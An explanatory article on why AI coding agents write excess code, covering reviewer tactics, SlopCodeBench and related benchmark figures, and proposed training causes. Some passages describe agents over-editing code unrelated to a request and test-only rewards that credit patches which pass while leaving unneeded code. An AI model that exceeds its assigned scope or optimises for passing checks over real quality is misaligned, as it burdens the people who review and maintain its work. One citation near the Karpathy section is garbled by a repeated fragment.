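# Why coding agents overengineer code, and how a human reviewer can keep it minimal

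## What overengineered code is and how it reaches a reviewer

Overengineering in software means building more code, structure or generality than the present requirements need. The product usually works, but whoever changes it later has more to read and keep consistent. Programmers were warning each other about this long before language models could write programs, and most of the vocabulary dates from then. Much new code now comes from coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit code in a loop until they judge a task done. Willison (2026), in *268 posts tagged “coding-agents”*, defines them by this loop, in which the model writes code and tools then compile, run or test it. Where a person still reads the code before it joins a shared program, that reviewer has the best chance of keeping the excess out.

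The reviewer aims for a minimal design, which is easy to read and has as few concepts, branches and lines as the present requirements allow. A branch is a point where the program chooses between paths, such as an "if". Squeezing ten clear lines into one cryptic line doesn't make a design minimal, because the result is hard to read.

Code is judged against its requirement, so a line count proves little by itself. In November 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, complained about agents that were rewriting it in Rust. In a passage that Willison quotes, Stenberg counted 185,000 lines of C in the original and 340,000 lines of Rust in the rewrite. Some of the increase may be bloat, but the two languages need different amounts of text to express the same thing. Somebody has to ask what the parts are for to find out how much is excess.

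### One change, from request to merge

In an invented example, an online shop's confirmation emails show a customer's total as 12500, and the owner wants it shown as 12,500. A developer types that request into a coding agent.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for one widely used agent, divides what follows into three overlapping phases of gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. Here the agent searches the project for the code that writes the email, reads that file and perhaps some nearby ones, edits a line, and runs the tests. If a test fails, it reads the error and edits again. A model alone can only produce text. The harness, the software around it, gives it tools, instructions and a working directory. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* also uses "harness" for this part of its agent.

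According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an agent's loop ordinarily stops when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. A typical run ends after the agent has edited the code and run tests. The size of the edit is not part of this stopping rule unless the developer includes it in the request.

Next the change goes up as a pull request, a proposed change submitted for review before anyone merges it into the shared code. What the reviewer mostly reads is the diff: the list of lines the change adds and removes, marked with plus and minus signs. Suppose the shop's invoices already print their amounts with commas, through a small function named `format_amount`. Then the whole change can be this, plus one line that makes the function available to the email code:

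```diff
- body = f"Total: {order.total}"
+ body = f"Total: {format_amount(order.total)}"
```

A reviewer reads a short change in a few seconds and approves it, and somebody merges it. The trouble starts when an agent answers the same request with 150 lines, the tests pass, and the description sounds sensible.

A diff shows the lines that changed, but not the function in another file that the agent could have used or the shorter solution that it never wrote. A reviewer who reads only the diff, however carefully, can miss both.

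### Four ways the same change can go wrong

The excess in those 150 lines can come from four faults, which are worth distinguishing because a reviewer has to look for each in a different place.

The most expensive is a missed simpler design. The agent picks a roundabout approach and then carries it out competently:

```python
order.total_text = format_amount(order.total)   # agent: store the text beside the number
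body = f"Total: {format_amount(order.total)}"   # simpler: make the text when the email needs it
```

Once the shop stores the text as well as the number, any code that changes an order must also update the text. The agent will write that update code, a database change to add the new field, and tests for both. The design makes each of those lines necessary, so a reviewer who reads line by line will find nothing to delete. The reviewer has to go back to the request and look for another way to meet it.

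Another fault is rewriting code that already exists:

```python
def format_amount(n): return f"{n:,}"   # invoices.py, there for years
def add_commas(n): return f"{n:,}"      # emails.py, new in this diff
```

In Python, `:,` formats a number with thousands separators. The new function, `add_commas`, is a code clone, which means it repeats the logic of other code, in the same or different words. Nothing is wrong with the function on its own, so a reviewer can find the duplication only by searching the rest of the project.

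Needless checks and layers, by contrast, sit in plain view in the diff:

```python
if order is None or order.total is None: return ""   # every order here has a total
formatter = FormatterFactory().create("thousands")   # the factory makes only this formatter
```

The check guards against a case that cannot occur, and it may also do harm. If a later mistake did produce an order without a total, the customer would receive an email with a blank in it and no developer would see an error. The factory and `format_amount` are both abstractions, meaning functions, classes or interfaces that let other code use something without knowing its details. `format_amount` is useful because invoices and emails both use it. The factory is unnecessary because it makes only one kind of object, so there is no choice for it to hide.

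Over-editing, finally, is changing more existing code than a fix requires, even though the result works:

```diff
- lines = [i.name for i in order.items]
+ item_names = [item.name for item in order.items]
```

The owner asked about the total, but this line lists the products. Even if the new names are better, the reviewer now has to confirm that every later use of `lines` changed too, and the one edit that matters is harder to find. To spot over-editing, the reviewer compares the removed lines with the request and asks why each needed to be removed.

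### Why passing tests do not settle the matter

A test for this request would create an order of 12500, produce the email and look for "12,500" in it. The one-line change passes, and so do the versions with the stored text, the clone, the factory and the renamed variables. The test compares the code's output with the expected output, regardless of how many lines produced it. Tests of speed or memory can catch waste that slows a program down, but an unnecessary factory adds negligible running time. An agent can also write tests for the parts it should not have added, and those pass too.

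Tests can still help indirectly. When a reviewer suspects that part of the code does nothing, someone can delete it and rerun the tests. If they still pass, that is evidence for the shorter version, and the more thorough the tests, the stronger the evidence.

In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, Cunningham (1992) described a finance program that a small team had built by growing a prototype. He warned that immature code may work fine and satisfy the customer completely, but that too much of it makes a program "unmasterable". He compared shipping such code to borrowing. A little debt speeds a team up if the team repays it promptly with a rewrite, and every minute spent on code that is not quite right counts as interest. This comparison gave rise to the term "technical debt", which means the future work that comes from a design that is quicker to ship than to maintain.

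Fowler (2019), in *Technical Debt*, gives the example of a feature that would take four days to add to a clear program but takes six in a muddled one. The two extra days are the interest on the debt. Clearing up the muddle would take five days, so doing that first is slower for one feature (nine days against six) but faster for three similar features (seventeen days against eighteen). Fowler adds that the interest is due only when someone works on the muddled part, so ugly code that nobody touches can stay as it is. The numbers are illustrative, and he concedes that real teams estimate them badly. The example still supports removing excess code at review, because no other code depends on it before the merge, and removing it may take one comment and another run of the agent.

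### Three older rules for telling need from excess

Calling code excessive means claiming that the task did not need it, and programmers have several ways to argue this. The most general comes from Frederick Brooks, who in *No Silver Bullet* divided the difficulties of software into essence, those inherent in its nature, and accidents, those that arise in producing it but are not inherent. His example of an accident was the bits and registers that programmers had to handle before high-level languages, a layer of complexity "never inherent in the program at all". In the shop, the total in the email is essential complexity because customers need to know what they owe, while the second, stored copy of the total is accidental.

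This stretches Brooks's meaning a little. He was writing mainly about tools and languages, and he counted the complexity of the design itself as essential, whereas programmers now commonly call any complication the problem didn't require "accidental". He also wrote that much complexity is arbitrary and comes from having to fit other people's systems, and that redesigning the software alone can't remove it. A reviewer should therefore ask about a confusing check in a diff before deleting it, because it may be there to handle a bank's confusing file format.

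"You aren't gonna need it", or YAGNI, is a rule about code written for future needs. It comes from Extreme Programming, a method of developing software in small steps. In *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About*, Beck recalls a colleague, Chet Hendrickson, who wanted to build something complicated immediately because the project would need it in three weeks. Beck answered every argument with "You aren't going to need it" until Hendrickson gave up and walked away. The rule on the C2 wiki page *You Arent Gonna Need It*, where its early users debated it, is to implement things when you actually need them, never when you merely foresee the need.

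Fowler (2015), in *Yagni*, lists the problems a premature feature can cause. If the guess was wrong, the team wasted the work of building it. Even if the guess was right, more urgent work had to wait, and the extra code slowed down every other change in the meantime. A feature that was right in outline also often turns out wrong in detail and needs repair. `FormatterFactory` is a small example because it adds structure for a second format that no one has asked for. Fowler's rule still allows tests, tidying that makes code easier to change, and preparation for future needs that adds no complexity.

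Beck's essay, most of which he had a model write for other models to read, argues that the rule still applies even though agents can write extra code with almost no effort. Typing was never the main problem. Early structure commits a team before it knows what it needs, however easy the code was to write. The essay adds that speculative structure from an agent "looks like diligence", which makes it hard to reject in review.

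"Don't repeat yourself", or DRY, comes from *The Pragmatic Programmer*, a 1999 book by Andrew Hunt and David Thomas. The rule requires each piece of knowledge to have one authoritative representation in the system, because two will sooner or later become inconsistent. Many people take it as a ban on similar-looking code, and Thomas called it one of the most misunderstood parts of the book in an interview with both men, *Orthogonality and the DRY Principle* (Venners, 2003). He gave an example close to the invented shop. When a client whose membership figures had grown into the tens of thousands asked for commas in all the numbers, he had to change the code in only one place. If the shop's program contained both `format_amount` and `add_commas`, a later switch from commas to spaces would require changing both, and a developer who knew of only one would leave invoices and emails with different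 number formats.

DRY and YAGNI can conflict. Udell (2011), in *Be authoritative to stay DRY*, explains that removing repetition is good and generalising too early is bad, but merging two pieces of code usually means generalising one of them. Thomas's reading helps to decide when to merge. Two functions that hold the same fact about the business should become one, but if they only happen to look alike today, a shared version may add a needless layer.

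### Karpathy's thousand lines

Andrej Karpathy, formerly a researcher at OpenAI and head of AI at Tesla, gave the best-known description of these faults in practice in his January 2026 notes on several weeks of programming with agents. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he had gone from writing about 80 per cent of his code by hand in November to leaving about 80 per cent to agents in December, and he called the change a "net huge improvement". The remaining weaknesses he listed included bloated abstractions, dead code that the agents left behind, and inefficient constructions of 1,000 lines that could be cut to 100.

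According to The Decoder, the agent shortens its code as soon as someone asks. In Karpathy's original wording, which survives in a copy of a Hacker News discussion on the site frontpage, the person suggests a specific alternative, "umm couldn't you just do this instead?", and the agent agrees and immediately cuts the code. The difference matters to a reviewer because, in his account, the agent could write the short version but needed someone to suggest it. He also reported that agents sometimes over-edited, changing or removing comments and code unrelated to the task, and that a few simple standing instructions had not fixed any of these problems.

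In a later interview, which Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes, Karpathy still found agents' code "very bloaty", with a lot of copy-paste and brittle abstractions. It worked, he said, but it was "really gross". Between them the two accounts cover all four faults. He was candid about the reviewer's side as well: *Claude Code #4*, *Claude Code #4*

*From The Before Times*, a roundup of news about such tools, quotes him saying that it is tempting to move on when a model's first attempt "seems to work ok".

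Karpathy's account is one expert's experience, not a measurement. He did not publish the tasks, count the lines or note how often an agent got the size right the first time, and 1,000 and 100 are plainly round numbers. People also remember absurd cases better than ordinary ones. His enthusiasm for agents makes the complaint more credible, since he had no interest in finding fault with them, but his account still can't show how often agents write too much code. Finding out whether the usual excess is tenfold or a tenth would require counting lines over many tasks and more than one programmer.

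## How much excess code agents write, and how it grows

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, measured agents' code on 36 programming problems, using 15 models. Each problem comes in stages called checkpoints, 196 in all. At the first checkpoint an agent writes a program from nothing. At every later one it receives a further specification and has to extend the program it already has. (An earlier version of the benchmark had 20 problems, and its figures differ.)

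In one of the problems, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The first version only has to find exact text and simple patterns in Python files. The second must also handle JavaScript and C++, the third must search by the structure of the code, the fourth must apply automatic fixes, and the fifth must support Go, Rust and Java. If the agent hard-codes Python's rules throughout the first version, it has to rewrite much of the program for the second and fifth versions. Under the YAGNI rule, it doesn't need to prepare for JavaScript in advance, but it should tidy the Python code once JavaScript support is required.

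The specifications define only the program's input and output, so the agent chooses the internal design. It never sees the tests. It starts each checkpoint with no memory of the earlier conversation, so it has to work from the code alone, as a new developer would. The standard prompt tells the agent to solve the specification completely and adds, "That is all you need to do." The main results come from this prompt, which includes no instruction to write clean code.

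### Putting numbers on erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues score the structure of the code separately from its correctness, using two measures. Structural erosion measures how much complexity is concentrated in a few functions. It is based on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function without branches scores 1, and each "if" or loop adds 1. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns.

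```
mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion   = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

verbosity = lines that are clones or match a wasteful pattern / all lines
```

The square root keeps length from dominating: if a function becomes four times as long without gaining a branch, its mass only doubles. The limit of 10 follows the bounds in Radon, a widely used code-analysis tool. Here is the calculation for an invented program with three functions:

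| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| B | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| C | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |

Only C exceeds the limit, so erosion is 72 divided by 101, or 0.71. A program with no function above the limit scores 0.

To measure verbosity, the researchers wrote 137 patterns based on code they had seen agents write, common style advice, and complaints on social media. Typical matches are a variable used only once, or a check for an empty list just before a loop that would do nothing with an empty list anyway. Verbosity is the share of lines that are cloned or match a pattern, counting lines that are both only once. If a 200-line program has 50 cloned lines and 40 lines that match a pattern, with 10 lines in both groups, its verbosity is 80 divided by 200, or 0.40.

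That wouldn't mean 40 per cent of the program could be deleted, because one copy of each duplicate has to stay and a wasteful passage is usually replaced by a shorter one. Verbosity therefore can't be converted into a ratio like Karpathy's ten to one.

### What happens as the program grows

Erosion rose during 77 per cent of the runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5 per cent. The average program had 3.6 functions with a complexity of 10 or more at the start and 23.7 such functions at the end. The average complexity of each program's worst function rose from 27.5 to 69.0.

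Opus 4.7's solution to a problem called forge shows how this happens. Over eight checkpoints, its main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and the function's complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used Python's standard library to read command-line options. By the last version, the agent had replaced this with a hand-written loop that had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, one for a value after a space and one for a value after an equals sign. It never wrote a shared helper function. The function got more complex at every checkpoint, but a reviewer who saw only one of those diffs might well have accepted it.

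Most of the growth in verbosity came from copying. The amount of duplicated structure rose by 96 per cent between start and finish, while the density of wasteful patterns, already present in the first version, rose by only 0.3 per cent. Duplication builds up as the agent extends its own code, so searching for duplicates becomes more worthwhile the longer agents have worked on a project.

Not all of these bloated programs worked. No agent passed every test at every checkpoint of any problem. GPT 5.5 came closest, passing every test at 14.8 per cent of the 196 checkpoints. This measure, the strict solve rate, is harsh because each checkpoint repeats the tests from earlier ones, so a single early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. On the tests of core functions alone, Opus 4.6 had the best rate, at 67.3 per cent.

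Strong models usually seem to produce code that works but whose structure gets worse. *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark that follows agents through the whole process of resolving a reported problem, measures declines in how code runs separately from declines in its structure. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4, 85 to 98 per cent of the declines in the code-writing part affected structure alone. For a weaker model, MiniMax-M2.7, most declines affected both. Tests would have caught most of the weaker model's declines but very few of the stronger models'.

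### Agents against 473 human repositories

Human-written programs also get messier with age. For a baseline, Orlanski and colleagues ran the same measurements on 473 open-source Python repositories.

| | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Human repositories, latest version | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Agents' programs, all checkpoints | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Human growth per step | 0.0022 | 0.0053 |
| Agents' growth per checkpoint | 0.0144 | 0.0264 |

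Agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded as the code in the 473 repositories, only 18 of which exceeded the agents' average verbosity. The repositories' scores varied little with popularity. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars scored 0.21 for verbosity and 0.33 for erosion, and projects with at least 10,000 stars scored 0.19 and 0.37. Comparing agents with a few famous projects therefore doesn't explain the gap.

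Carefully written code can also have a high verbosity score. Hugging Face's transformers library, a large collection of machine-learning models, scores 0.45, mainly because it keeps a separate implementation for each model family.

The growth rates are harder to interpret than the levels. Per step, verbosity rose about six and a half times as fast in agents' code as in human code, and erosion five times as fast. But a step in a human project is the gap between two commits (saved changes) out of at most 30 that the researchers drew at random from the project's history. A step for an agent is a checkpoint, which adds a whole feature to a small program, and even late in a problem the lines an agent changed came to almost 30 per cent of the code. These steps are too different to conclude that agents damage code five times as fast for the same amount of work. It is fairer to compare how often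 code got worse, and that difference is smaller. Verbosity rose in 68 per cent of human repositories with enough history and in 75.5 per cent of agents' runs. Erosion rose in 53 per cent of those repositories and 77 per cent of the runs.

### Some models improved and others did not

The averages hide a split between two families of models:

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 0.73 | 0.50 |
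| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

OpenAI's models got clearly better over four releases, while Anthropic's got slightly worse over three. Anthropic's change is small compared with the spread between individual checkpoints, which is about 0.2 in either direction. Each company's models ran in that company's own harness, Codex or Claude Code, which may explain part of the difference. Excess code doesn't automatically shrink as models get better at solving problems. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both passed more core tests than Opus 4.5 but scored worse on structure.

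Later models don't continue these trends neatly. Snorkel AI, which helped to fund the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard for it. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* lists erosion of 0.70 for Opus 5.5, 0.66 for GPT 5.6 Sol and 0.56 for GPT 6 Astra. Both GPT scores are higher than GPT 5.5's 0.49. The settings affect these scores a good deal. The GPT 5.6 Sol and GPT 6 Astra runs used extra-high reasoning effort, which lets a model think for longer before it acts. At medium effort, GPT 6 Astra's erosion was 0.70. The Opus 5.5 run also used medium effort, while the runs in the paper mostly used high.

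The leaderboard's verbosity figures differ from the paper's, even for the same model. An older copy from Snorkel AI lists 0.27 for GPT 5.5, while the paper lists 0.32. But within the newer leaderboard, GPT 6 Astra at extra-high effort scores 0.16, compared with 0.38 for GPT 5.6 Sol and 0.35 for Opus 5.5. So a model can cut much of its repetition and still write very large functions.

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) ran 35 of the 36 problems in a different harness with four other recent models. When the agents received no feedback on their code, erosion works out to roughly 0.4 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and between 0.6 and 0.8 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. All four models had higher erosion than the human average. The paper does not rank the models by these levels because the runs used different providers and software versions.

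### What a stricter prompt gained and cost

Orlanski and colleagues tested whether agents write better code when asked to, using two prompts on three models. The "anti-slop" prompt lists things to avoid, including abnormal defensive checks, single-use variables, trivial wrappers and functions that do everything. The "plan-first" prompt repeats most of that list and adds instructions to plan, write the simple solution, check it and then tidy up.

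| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict solve rate | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | standard | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| | anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
| | plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | standard | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| | anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| | plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% | $0.83 |
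| GPT 5.5 | standard | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| | anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |
| | plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | $1.61 |

The anti-slop prompt helped a great deal. With it, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 both produced code with less erosion than the average human repository, and GPT 5.5's verbosity came close to the human level. Since the same models could write tidier programs when asked, a good part of the excess must come from how the agent interprets the task.

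When asked for leaner code, GPT 5.5 had a lower strict solve rate, which fell from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent, or from 29 checkpoints to 18. GPT 5.3 Codex's rate did not fall. The size of GPT 5.5's loss is uncertain because Orlanski and colleagues list only one run for each combination of model and prompt, and the repeated tests can turn one mistake into several failed checkpoints. On the tests that were new at each checkpoint, GPT 5.5 fell from 28.1 to 24.0 per cent, while GPT 5.4 rose by two points. Agents told to avoid defensive checks may have left out some that the hidden error-handling tests require, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause. Anyone who asks an agent for leaner code should rerun the tests afterwards and check the error cases in particular.

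The prompts also did little to slow the growth of excess code. Agents started with a cleaner first version, but the code then mostly deteriorated at the usual rate. The exception was GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code improved from start to finish. A clean first pull request is therefore weak evidence that the tenth will be clean.

### Evidence from programmers and their projects

No programmer steers the agent in these benchmarks, but Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026) studied programmers working with an assistant in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*. They observed 20 students as each solved four Python tasks, two with GitHub Copilot running GPT-4.1 and two without outside help, including web search. The assisted solutions averaged 75.2 lines, compared with 45.6 for the unassisted ones. They were also more complex (15.1 against 6.6 on average) and scored lower on the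 maintainability index (76.1 against 86.0), where higher is better.

The 65 per cent difference is not a reliable measure of excess code, because many of the unassisted solutions were unfinished. Of the 40 assisted solutions, 35 ran, compared with only 19 of the 40 unassisted ones, and seven of the unassisted solutions were pseudocode or plain English. Half-finished programs are short, so the study can't separate the extra lines that made the assisted programs work from the lines nobody needed. It shows only that people with an assistant end up with more code and more working code. Comparing only the correct, running solutions would give a better estimate of the excess.

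*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites several analyses of public GitHub code that found more duplication and more churn (frequent rewriting of recent code) as developers adopted AI assistants. One is a 2025 report by GitClear, which sells code-analysis tools and so has a commercial interest in the subject. These increases may also have other causes, such as a change in who publishes code.

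Orlanski and colleagues avoided part of that problem by comparing each repository with its own earlier state. In 321 projects with enough commits before and after January 2024, verbosity typically rose by 0.002 and erosion by 0.014, and 59 per cent of the projects were more eroded afterwards. These rises are tiny, smaller than the average change at a single checkpoint of the benchmark. They don't show that agents' own contributions were clean, because the researchers didn't know which commits agents had helped to write, and maintainers may have cleaned up or rejected the worst contributions.

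By contrast, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *code_transformed* that maintainability scores across about 22,000 GitHub repositories linked to research papers began to rise after early 2023, most clearly outside computer science. This may be because scientists who aren't trained programmers get tidier code from a model than they would write themselves.

### Why some comparisons favour the models

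*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, calls it a recurring finding that model-written code is longer than necessary and degrades as agents extend it. Its evidence for the degradation comes from SlopCodeBench, so it doesn't independently confirm that benchmark's results. At least three comparisons had different results.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took 100 stretches of history from real Python projects, each covering 71 commits and 233 days on average. Starting from the old version, one agent worked out what was missing and another wrote the code, with up to 20 rounds to make the newer version's tests pass. On the tasks they completed, all 20 models changed fewer lines than the human developers. However, all 20 scored worse than the humans on the maintainability index, while 15 scored better on Pylint, a tool that checks surface conventions such as naming and line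 length.

The shorter patches are weak evidence against overengineering because the task encouraged short patches. The prompt told the coding agents to make only necessary changes and not to "over-develop". The agents were also trying to make a list of failing tests pass, whereas the human developers had spent months on whatever their projects needed, including work that no test required. Chen and colleagues interpret the extra human lines as an effort to structure the code through abstraction and modules. They may be right, but some of those lines probably served other purposes.

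How a patch can be shorter and leave less maintainable code becomes clearer from the index itself. Xu and colleagues give the standard formula:

```
index = 171 − 5.2 × ln(volume) − 0.23 × complexity − 16.2 × ln(lines)
```

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm and volume measures how many symbols the code contains. Doubling the number of lines lowers the index by 16.2 × 0.69, or about 11 points, as much as 49 extra branches would. The index therefore largely measures the size of the code, while patch length counts the lines changed. An agent that adds ten lines to a large file lowers the index with a short patch, while a developer who splits that file into three can raise it with a long one. Because the formula subtracts points for length, the longer programs in Saghi and colleagues' study were bound to score lower for that reason alone, so their lower index isn't independent of the finding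 that they were longer.

In the other two comparisons, models answered short, self-contained problems from programming contests and practice sites. Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, ran SonarQube, a tool that looks for rule violations, on solutions by people and by GPT-4o. For introductory problems with a plain prompt, SonarQube estimated that an issue would take an average of 3.75 minutes to fix in the model's code and 7.20 minutes in the human code. The model's code was also far less likely to contain what SonarQube counts as bugs. But on the same introductory problems, it was more likely to have "code smells", SonarQube's term for passages that are hard to maintain. When three of the researchers ran 15 of the plain-prompt solutions, about half failed, while the human ones all passed. A version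 of the model with extra training had the cleanest code by most measures but the lowest pass rate, 47 per cent, so its clean code can't be counted as minimal design.

Xu and colleagues compared code written by models and human contestants for 200 problems from the contest site Codeforces. All but one of the models wrote less complex code than the contestants did in C and C++, but every model wrote more complex code in Python. The human solutions ranked last for maintainability in C and C++ and second to last in Python.

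Contest code is a weak standard for comparison because people write it under time pressure for an automatic judge, and nobody has to maintain it. A short problem also gives a model little opportunity for the faults that matter most in a real project, since there is no existing function to duplicate, no second feature to fit into the first, and little reason to add an extra layer. Both comparisons also used single answers from older models rather than agents that edit code in a loop. These results are compatible with SlopCodeBench, because model code can be tidier than a contestant's hurried solution and still be twice as eroded as a maintained project. The maintained project is the relevant standard for someone reviewing pull requests.

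### What erosion and verbosity leave out

These measures are best at finding duplicated code, one of the four faults in the shop example. They also catch oversized functions and some needless checks. But an unnecessary layer can improve the scores. Suppose an agent adds four functions to the invented three-function program above, and each one only passes a request along. Each has a complexity of 1 and a length of 4 lines, so its mass is 2. The total mass rises from 101 to 109, and erosion falls from 0.71 to 0.66. Verbosity also falls, as long as the new lines don't copy others or match a pattern, because the program now has more lines to divide by.

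Splitting a function has a stronger effect. If the agent splits function C, which has a complexity of 12, into two functions with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion drops to zero even though the agent removed no branches.

Chapados and colleagues saw something close to this on real programs. After each edit, their software sent the agent a list of changed functions with a complexity above 6. On SlopCodeBench, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. The researchers then merged functions that were called from only one place back into their callers, both in these programs and in programs from agents that had received only a general reminder. For three of the four models, between 8 and 18 per cent of the improvement survived. Some of the simplification was real, since total branching fell by 14 to 21 per cent for those models. Splitting can also make code easier to read. In a sample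 of 20 large improvements, 17 had divided the code into named parts that someone could test separately. But a good erosion score may mean that an agent has split up complex code without simplifying it, and a reviewer has to read the resulting functions to find out.

Neither measure shows whether the agent missed a simpler design, because neither compares the agent's program with an alternative. Agents also start every SlopCodeBench program from an empty folder, so the benchmark can't show whether they change more code than necessary when they fix a bug, or whether they overlook existing functions in somebody else's project. Another benchmark, RepoReuse, covers overlooked functions.

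Even for what they do cover, the scores predict trouble poorly. Orlanski and colleagues found a correlation of −0.02 between erosion at one checkpoint and success at the next, which is practically none. Line count was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.21 with success at the next checkpoint and 0.50 with its cost, against 0.17 for erosion and cost. Length itself may not be the cause, because programs are longest late in a problem, when more old tests apply.

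Patel and colleagues tested the consequences more directly. In 1,377 tasks from real projects, they removed the bodies of some functions and had agents rewrite them. Once the rewritten code passed the existing tests, an agent attempted the same follow-up task on both the agent's version and the original human one. Agents solved fewer follow-up tasks on the agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and the largest drop was 13.1 percentage points. Neither the size nor the complexity of the first rewrite helped predict which version would fail.

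Changes to input checks or error handling in the rewritten code raised the odds that the agent's version would be the one to fail by a factor of 1.83, though the whole statistical model explained only a small part of the outcomes. In some cases the agent had added a check that rejected certain input. In others it had supplied an empty value where the human code would have stopped with an error, much like the needless check in the shop's email code. A check like that takes up one line of a diff and barely changes either score.

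## Why agents write more than a task needs

Agents can write shorter, tidier code when someone asks for it, so lack of ability can't be the whole explanation. People have proposed at least eight other explanations, but few rest on experiments with code. Experiments show that a little training on deletions makes a model delete more, and that the same model writes longer code in some harnesses than in others. The evidence for most of the other proposed causes is indirect, and some are little more than plausible guesses.

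### A reward that counts tests and ignores lines

Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) notes that the score often comes from running the code.

Suppose an attempt earns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Extra code then pays whenever it is more likely to rescue a failing attempt than to break a passing one:

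```
tests only:       add it if  p(rescue) − p(break) > 0
price on size:    add it if  p(rescue) − p(break) > price per line × lines
```

A three-line check that rescues one attempt in 200 and never breaks anything is worth adding under the first rule. If each line lowers the reward by 0.002, the check loses 0.006 and gains only 0.005, so the best policy leaves it out. The theory therefore predicts a lot of defensive code, such as default values and caught errors. It explains a needless factory less well, because a factory rescues nothing and a reward that ignores size only fails to penalize it.

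Many fixes pass the tests but leave in code that the developers removed. In *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) took 34 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in Python projects. In all 34, the developers' own fix had removed code, and the researchers added a check that fails if that code is still there. Four recent models made 136 attempts. Of the 86 that passed the original tests, 29 failed the new check. Some of the 29 may be sound repairs, since a program can work with the old code left in, but a reward based on the original tests would have given all of them full credit.

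The claim that this reward made the models write defensive code is conjecture. Karpathy (2025) wrote that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions", the errors that stop a program. He blamed reinforcement learning but admitted that he didn't know what the labs were doing in it.

Two companies say they have trained models to avoid this excess. Cognition says it taught its model SWE-1.5 to write clean code, with fewer unnecessary blocks for catching errors. Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) describes a reward that subtracts points for needless branching, duplicated logic and dead code, and adds points for small patches and reuse. On a benchmark called Slop-Bench, Cosine's model scored 5.6 points (about 28 per cent) higher than Kimi K2.6, the model it was built on. The theory predicts this improvement, but Cosine sells the model and compared it with a version that had none of the extra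 training. A fairer test would give two copies the same training and include the penalties for only one.

More reinforcement learning may lengthen the work in other ways. Cognition reports in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that as it scaled up this training, it noticed overthinking and excessive self-checking in its own use of the model. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes a known flaw in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, that lengthens responses, especially wrong ones. It adds that nobody seems to have measured whether longer reasoning leads to longer code.

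### Training on one task at a time

A developer who writes a muddled function may have to change it months later. If a training attempt ends when the tests have run, the model never has to extend its own design, and the score doesn't reflect how hard that would have been. Cosine also argues that models learn to satisfy short-term tests, and that the duplication and complexity become visible only at scale.

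The theory predicts that agents will do worst at extending their own code, and SlopCodeBench found that agents' programs deteriorate as they grow. However, anything that adds a little unnecessary code at every step would have the same effect, so this finding is weak evidence for the theory. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on isolated tasks and another on long sequences, then compare their code.

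A reward that covers several checkpoints but still counts only test results may do little to discourage messy code, because erosion in SlopCodeBench barely predicted failure at the next checkpoint.

### Raters who favour more code

Some training uses raters' judgments as well as tests. People compare two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. A language model can also do the comparing. If these raters favour the longer of two equally good answers, training will produce padding. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites research on general text which found that much of the improvement in reward came from longer responses.

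In the clearest experiment on code, *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to judge whether solutions to programming-contest problems were correct, before and after adding functions that the programs never called. Adding eight unused functions, with no other change, raised the share of correct Python programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted from 80 to 89 per cent, and the share of wrong ones from 37 to 53 per cent.

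A single unused function had no consistent effect across the six judges in the study. GPT-4o accepted fewer correct Python programs when they contained one. Adding one needless helper function therefore doesn't reliably make a program more likely to be accepted. The judges were also deciding whether code was correct, rather than which of two working versions was better.

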